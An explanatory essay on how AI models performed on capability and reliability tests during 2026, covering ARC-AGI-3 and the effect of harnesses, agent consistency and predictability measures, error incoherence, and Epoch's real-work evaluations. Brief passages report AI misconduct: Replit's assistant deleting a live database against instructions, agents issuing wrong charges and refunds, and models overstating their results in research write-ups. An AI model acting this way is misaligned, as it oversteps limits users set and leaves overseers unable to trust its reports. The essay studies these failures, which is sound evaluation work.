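An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and the test stops it once it has taken five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 6.7%. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games, so a perfect score requires much better than average human play.

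ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts from the spring. In one common failure, the model correctly noticed an action's local effect but built a false theory of the whole game around it. Scores rose within months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the first near-perfect result, in September. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's November score on the standard setup, and his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes GPT-6.2 Astra's.

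| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest thinking level needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

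### Where the ability lies

The two setups use the same model and the same games but differ in what they keep between actions. The standard setup discards the model's private thinking after every action and keeps only its visible notes. The adapted setup keeps the private thinking and condenses the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect on an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, which also cut off the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. With its thinking kept and the record condensed, it scored 38.3% and wrote about one-sixth as much text. It no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. Neither change gave it any information about the games, so a large part of its low score must have come from forgetting.

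TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite lesson from the September results. ("Harness" means scaffolding.) It is right that the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% changes both the model and the setup. The table allows a fairer comparison: on the standard setup, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and adapting the setup added another 37, so better models and better memory both contributed a lot.

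It is less clear which part of the memory matters. With its thinking level set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. If it did no private thinking in that mode, there was none to keep, so the gain must have come from how the adapted setup handles long histories. ARC Prize can't settle the question because it can't see what OpenAI's software stores. With a low level of thinking, Astra scored only 17.5% on the standard setup, half its score with none. Perhaps it did some of the work in private that it would otherwise have written in its notes, and then lost that work.

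The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats all companies' models alike. The foundation also thinks a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable thing to test, but the setup therefore tests note-taking as well as planning, while people play these games with their memory intact. The adapted score is more relevant to whether a model can plan in a finished product that keeps its history. The gap is probably not limited to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's results table, which appears to show each model's best run, lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2.

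Some software supplies the model with a strategy. In early tests, researchers designed one such harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with and without it. Some of the ability came from the people who wrote the strategy, and the improvement did not carry over reliably to other games.

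A more general method is to have the model write code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier play, and use it to plan. This resembles writing a problem for a planner, except that the model must first discover the rules and can correct them. Two Claude models scored 99% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran games with low scores using a stronger model or more thinking and kept the better result. Still, Sol had scored 38.3% on the same games with better memory alone. Smaller models seem to benefit too. The company Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first mid-competition prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the company won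 the final competition with 72.56%.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being able to run code. Its notes used its own shorthand for sequences of moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. The notes are evidence against the claim that a system trained on text cannot build a usable model of an unfamiliar world. They are weaker evidence for hybrid designs, because a language model produced the symbols itself.

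The speed of the improvement also raises some doubt about how general it is. The games are scored automatically, so developers could generate thousands of similar ones and train models on them with RLVR. The foundation suspects that models were trained this way for its two earlier tests, partly because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code without being told it. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such training less effective but does not rule it out.

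The games are also simpler than a task such as planning a product launch. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite way to win, and a mistake wastes only a few moves. A company planning a launch faces competitors who react, goals that its managers may change halfway through, and steps that it cannot undo.

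## How dependable the strongest systems are

A company that lets an agent handle part of a product launch needs to know how often the agent will fail and whether anyone can predict when. Results in mathematics and the growth of time horizons show that models now succeed at much harder tasks than before, but not whether they have become more consistent or whether their remaining failures are easier to predict.

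### Four parts of reliability

Regulators of aviation and nuclear power do not accept good average performance as proof that a system is safe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and defines twelve measures of them.

Consistency is about what happens when an agent repeats the same task under the same conditions. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

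(2p − 1)²,

and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. It is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The agents in this table are invented.

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Tasks solved at least once in five runs | Tasks solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half of the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
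| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 0.36 | nearly 100% | 33% |
| Never solves a task | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The first two agents are equally accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first one. A drawback of the measure is that the useless agent in the last row gets a perfect score. If that agent improved until it solved every task half the time, its consistency would fall from 1 to 0.

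Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. An agent that solves 60% of tasks with the original instructions and 54% with reworded ones scores 0.9. This ratio can hide some fragility, because an agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail.

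To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those reports which results to check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success.

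The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, gets a near-perfect 0.99, even though one of those violations might resemble Replit's AI assistant deleting a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score.

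### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, each made five attempts at every task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research, and τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes.

Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even when the researchers set the models' randomness to zero where the developers allow it. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

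Other parts of reliability improved. Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still common among the violations. Their stated confidence also matched their success rate more closely. But discrimination, which is how well that confidence separates successes from failures, improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA, it was worse for some of the newest models than for older ones. Users of these models can therefore estimate fairly well how many results will be wrong, but not always which ones.

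The finding on consistency is less discouraging than it sounds. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, partly because the formula gives a model full marks on every task that it always fails. Faulty tests also make agents look less reliable than they are. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, measured predictability improved the most, because agents no longer lost marks for being confident in correct answers that the answer key marked wrong.

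Some other tests show large gains in consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, on finding the causes of technical faults. Each made three passes over the cases. The share of cases solved at least once was only two to seven points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some passes and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved every time must have risen by at least 26 points. With Luna, the same agent scored 62% on one pass and 76% on another, so a developer who ran each of two agents once could easily pick the worse one.

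Scaffolding can have a similar effect. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compares agents against models that write a program in a single pass, on 17 tasks with five trials per task. Most of the agents' gains came from succeeding more often at tasks that the single-pass models already solved some of the time.

Models remain erratic on tasks near the limit of their ability. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test based on xiangqi (Chinese chess), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22.1% of 119 cases on an average try. It solved 38.7% at least once in three tries but only 5.9% all three times. One explanation for all these results is that stronger models become consistent at tasks that weaker models solved occasionally, and begin to solve harder tasks occasionally. Average consistency would then change little on a benchmark with many of these harder tasks.

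Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one kind of scaffolding for each, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. Other evidence supports their finding on rewording, though. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that superficial changes to the questions in MMLU, a collection of exams, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The paper attributes the drops to memorized questions, but it also ranks science and mathematics as the most contaminated subjects, so memorization does not explain the especially large drops in law and ethics well. Small changes in wording can also change the meaning of a legal question.

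### Whether errors become more random

Someone who wants to reduce a model's errors needs to know whether it keeps making the same mistake or a different one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, and one that switches between options has high variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. It tests Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. In an artificial environment built for the purpose, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

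A higher share of random errors does not have to mean more of them. These figures are invented.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence | Error after averaging five independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.32 |
| Larger | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% | 0.032 |

The larger model is three times as incoherent, but it has less bias and less variance. Its errors are also easier to reduce, because averaging five independent answers divides the variance by five and leaves the bias unchanged. For the same reason, voting worked for the million-step Tower of Hanoi but would fail on any step where the model prefers a wrong move.

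Random errors are harder to guard against than errors from bias for a user who takes only one answer, because a list of known weaknesses won't predict them. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares random errors to industrial accidents, and errors from bias to the failures of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

Harder tasks do not always make results less consistent. Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, consistency usually rose steadily or fell steadily as tasks got harder, depending on the model. Rabanser and colleagues had expected the middle level to produce the least consistent results, since agents should mostly solve the easy tasks and mostly fail the hard ones. A model whose consistency rises on hard tasks may be failing them every time. Its computing costs are still likely to become less predictable, as they did for most models. Gemini and many Claude models also took more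 actions on hard tasks.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and kept each one only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong in four tries. Each question also had to involve a simple, familiar task, and a failure had to look absurd. The final 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but not the logic.

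The five best models score about 97% on one try but 85.8% by the strict measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family under the strict measure only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, well below 85.8%.

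GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors were independent, it would have achieved a perfect result on 70% of families, but it achieved one on 92.4%. Nearly all of its errors must therefore be in about ten of the 136 families, where it got roughly three in ten answers wrong. This is better for users than the same number of errors spread evenly, because someone who has found a model's weak spots can avoid them or check the answers there.

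Some leading models did less well. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a perfect result on 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 on 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models on 18.6%. When one success in four tries was enough, the five best models solved every family, so they can answer these questions but do not always do so.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors of visual perception, 73% of the total, were mainly misjudgments of a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounts of objects (23%). Visual errors are so common partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but the figures imply that models went wrong about twice as often on questions with an image as on those without.

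Extra thinking probably did less for these errors because a model thinks in words. If it counts five mugs in a picture of four, further reasoning starts from the wrong number. Models do much worse on some other visual tasks. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results on 85 questions, such as counting tangled loops, with each model at its highest effort setting. GPT-5.5 answered nine correctly and Claude Fable 5 only three, while three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task. Such consistent failures are easy to predict, but repeating the question would do little to fix them.

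### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by hand. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in the follow-up *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a second round the next month.

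None of the six models in the second round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models worked at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. A model can average 82% and still fall short of the employee standard because the parts it misses may be the important ones. For example, a research summary might satisfy nine of ten requirements and still be unusable because it leads with a minor finding.

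Comparing this test with Humanity's First Exam suggests that a model's dependability varies by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was far more consistent than Claude Fable 5.2 on the easy questions (92.4% against 73.7%), but it scored 17 points lower on Epoch's tasks. A company can't tell from either result alone which model would do its own work more reliably.

On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a problem for the common remedy of having an agent check and revise its own work. A model that rates its first draft above a good human one is unlikely to change it, and more thinking time won't help if the model uses it to defend the draft.

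An Epoch study from earlier in October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly by having two models try to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but fell short, even though they already knew of the human method.

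The models' write-ups also overstated their results. For someone who delegates research, this may matter more than the weak results themselves, because a failed experiment with an accurate report costs only money, while an exaggerated report can lead to further work on a method that barely helps. This is a failure of predictability on a task with no answer key, where a reader has little besides the report to judge the work by.

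The comparison was demanding because the human method was already known to work, and many ideas that researchers try fail. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that agents lack creativity and judgement in such work, but it leaves open how quickly better training and scaffolding could change that.

### How people compare

People would also find some of these standards hard to meet. The human raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions, according to Faisal, lower than the five best models' scores on the full set. The selection of questions favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly and at least one model had failed. The raters did not take the strict test, but if their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21%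 of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since people's errors must cluster too.

The gap between people and models has also closed on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and the statement on the benchmark's website that they outperform every model is now crossed out. With so few participants, a difference of a point or two means little.

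People, like language models, can answer the same question differently the second time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people short problems such as "Ali is facing Chicago. Ali turns right. Chicago is BLANK Ali", and later repeated the ones they had got wrong. Their first and second answers were only moderately consistent.

People are clearly ahead in other tests, including the visual tasks and *SlackBench* (2026), which tests agents on collaborative software projects. Three researchers averaged 84.5% on *SlackBench*, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 92%, and most leading agents scored well below that. But the researchers could use AI tools such as Claude Code, so their result shows what people can do with AI. People can also meet Epoch's standard, because it is what the organisation expects of its staff in their normal work.

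Replacing people with a model changes the pattern of mistakes, even where average error rates are similar. Twenty clerks who each misread 3% of forms will mostly misread different ones, so a second clerk catches many of the errors. Twenty copies of one model may all misread the same form, so a check by another copy may miss the error. But a developer who finds the fault can correct it in every copy at once.

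How much reliability a system needs also depends on whether a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reads its code before running it, but it would be unacceptable for issuing refunds without human review, because each failure would take effect before anyone could correct it.
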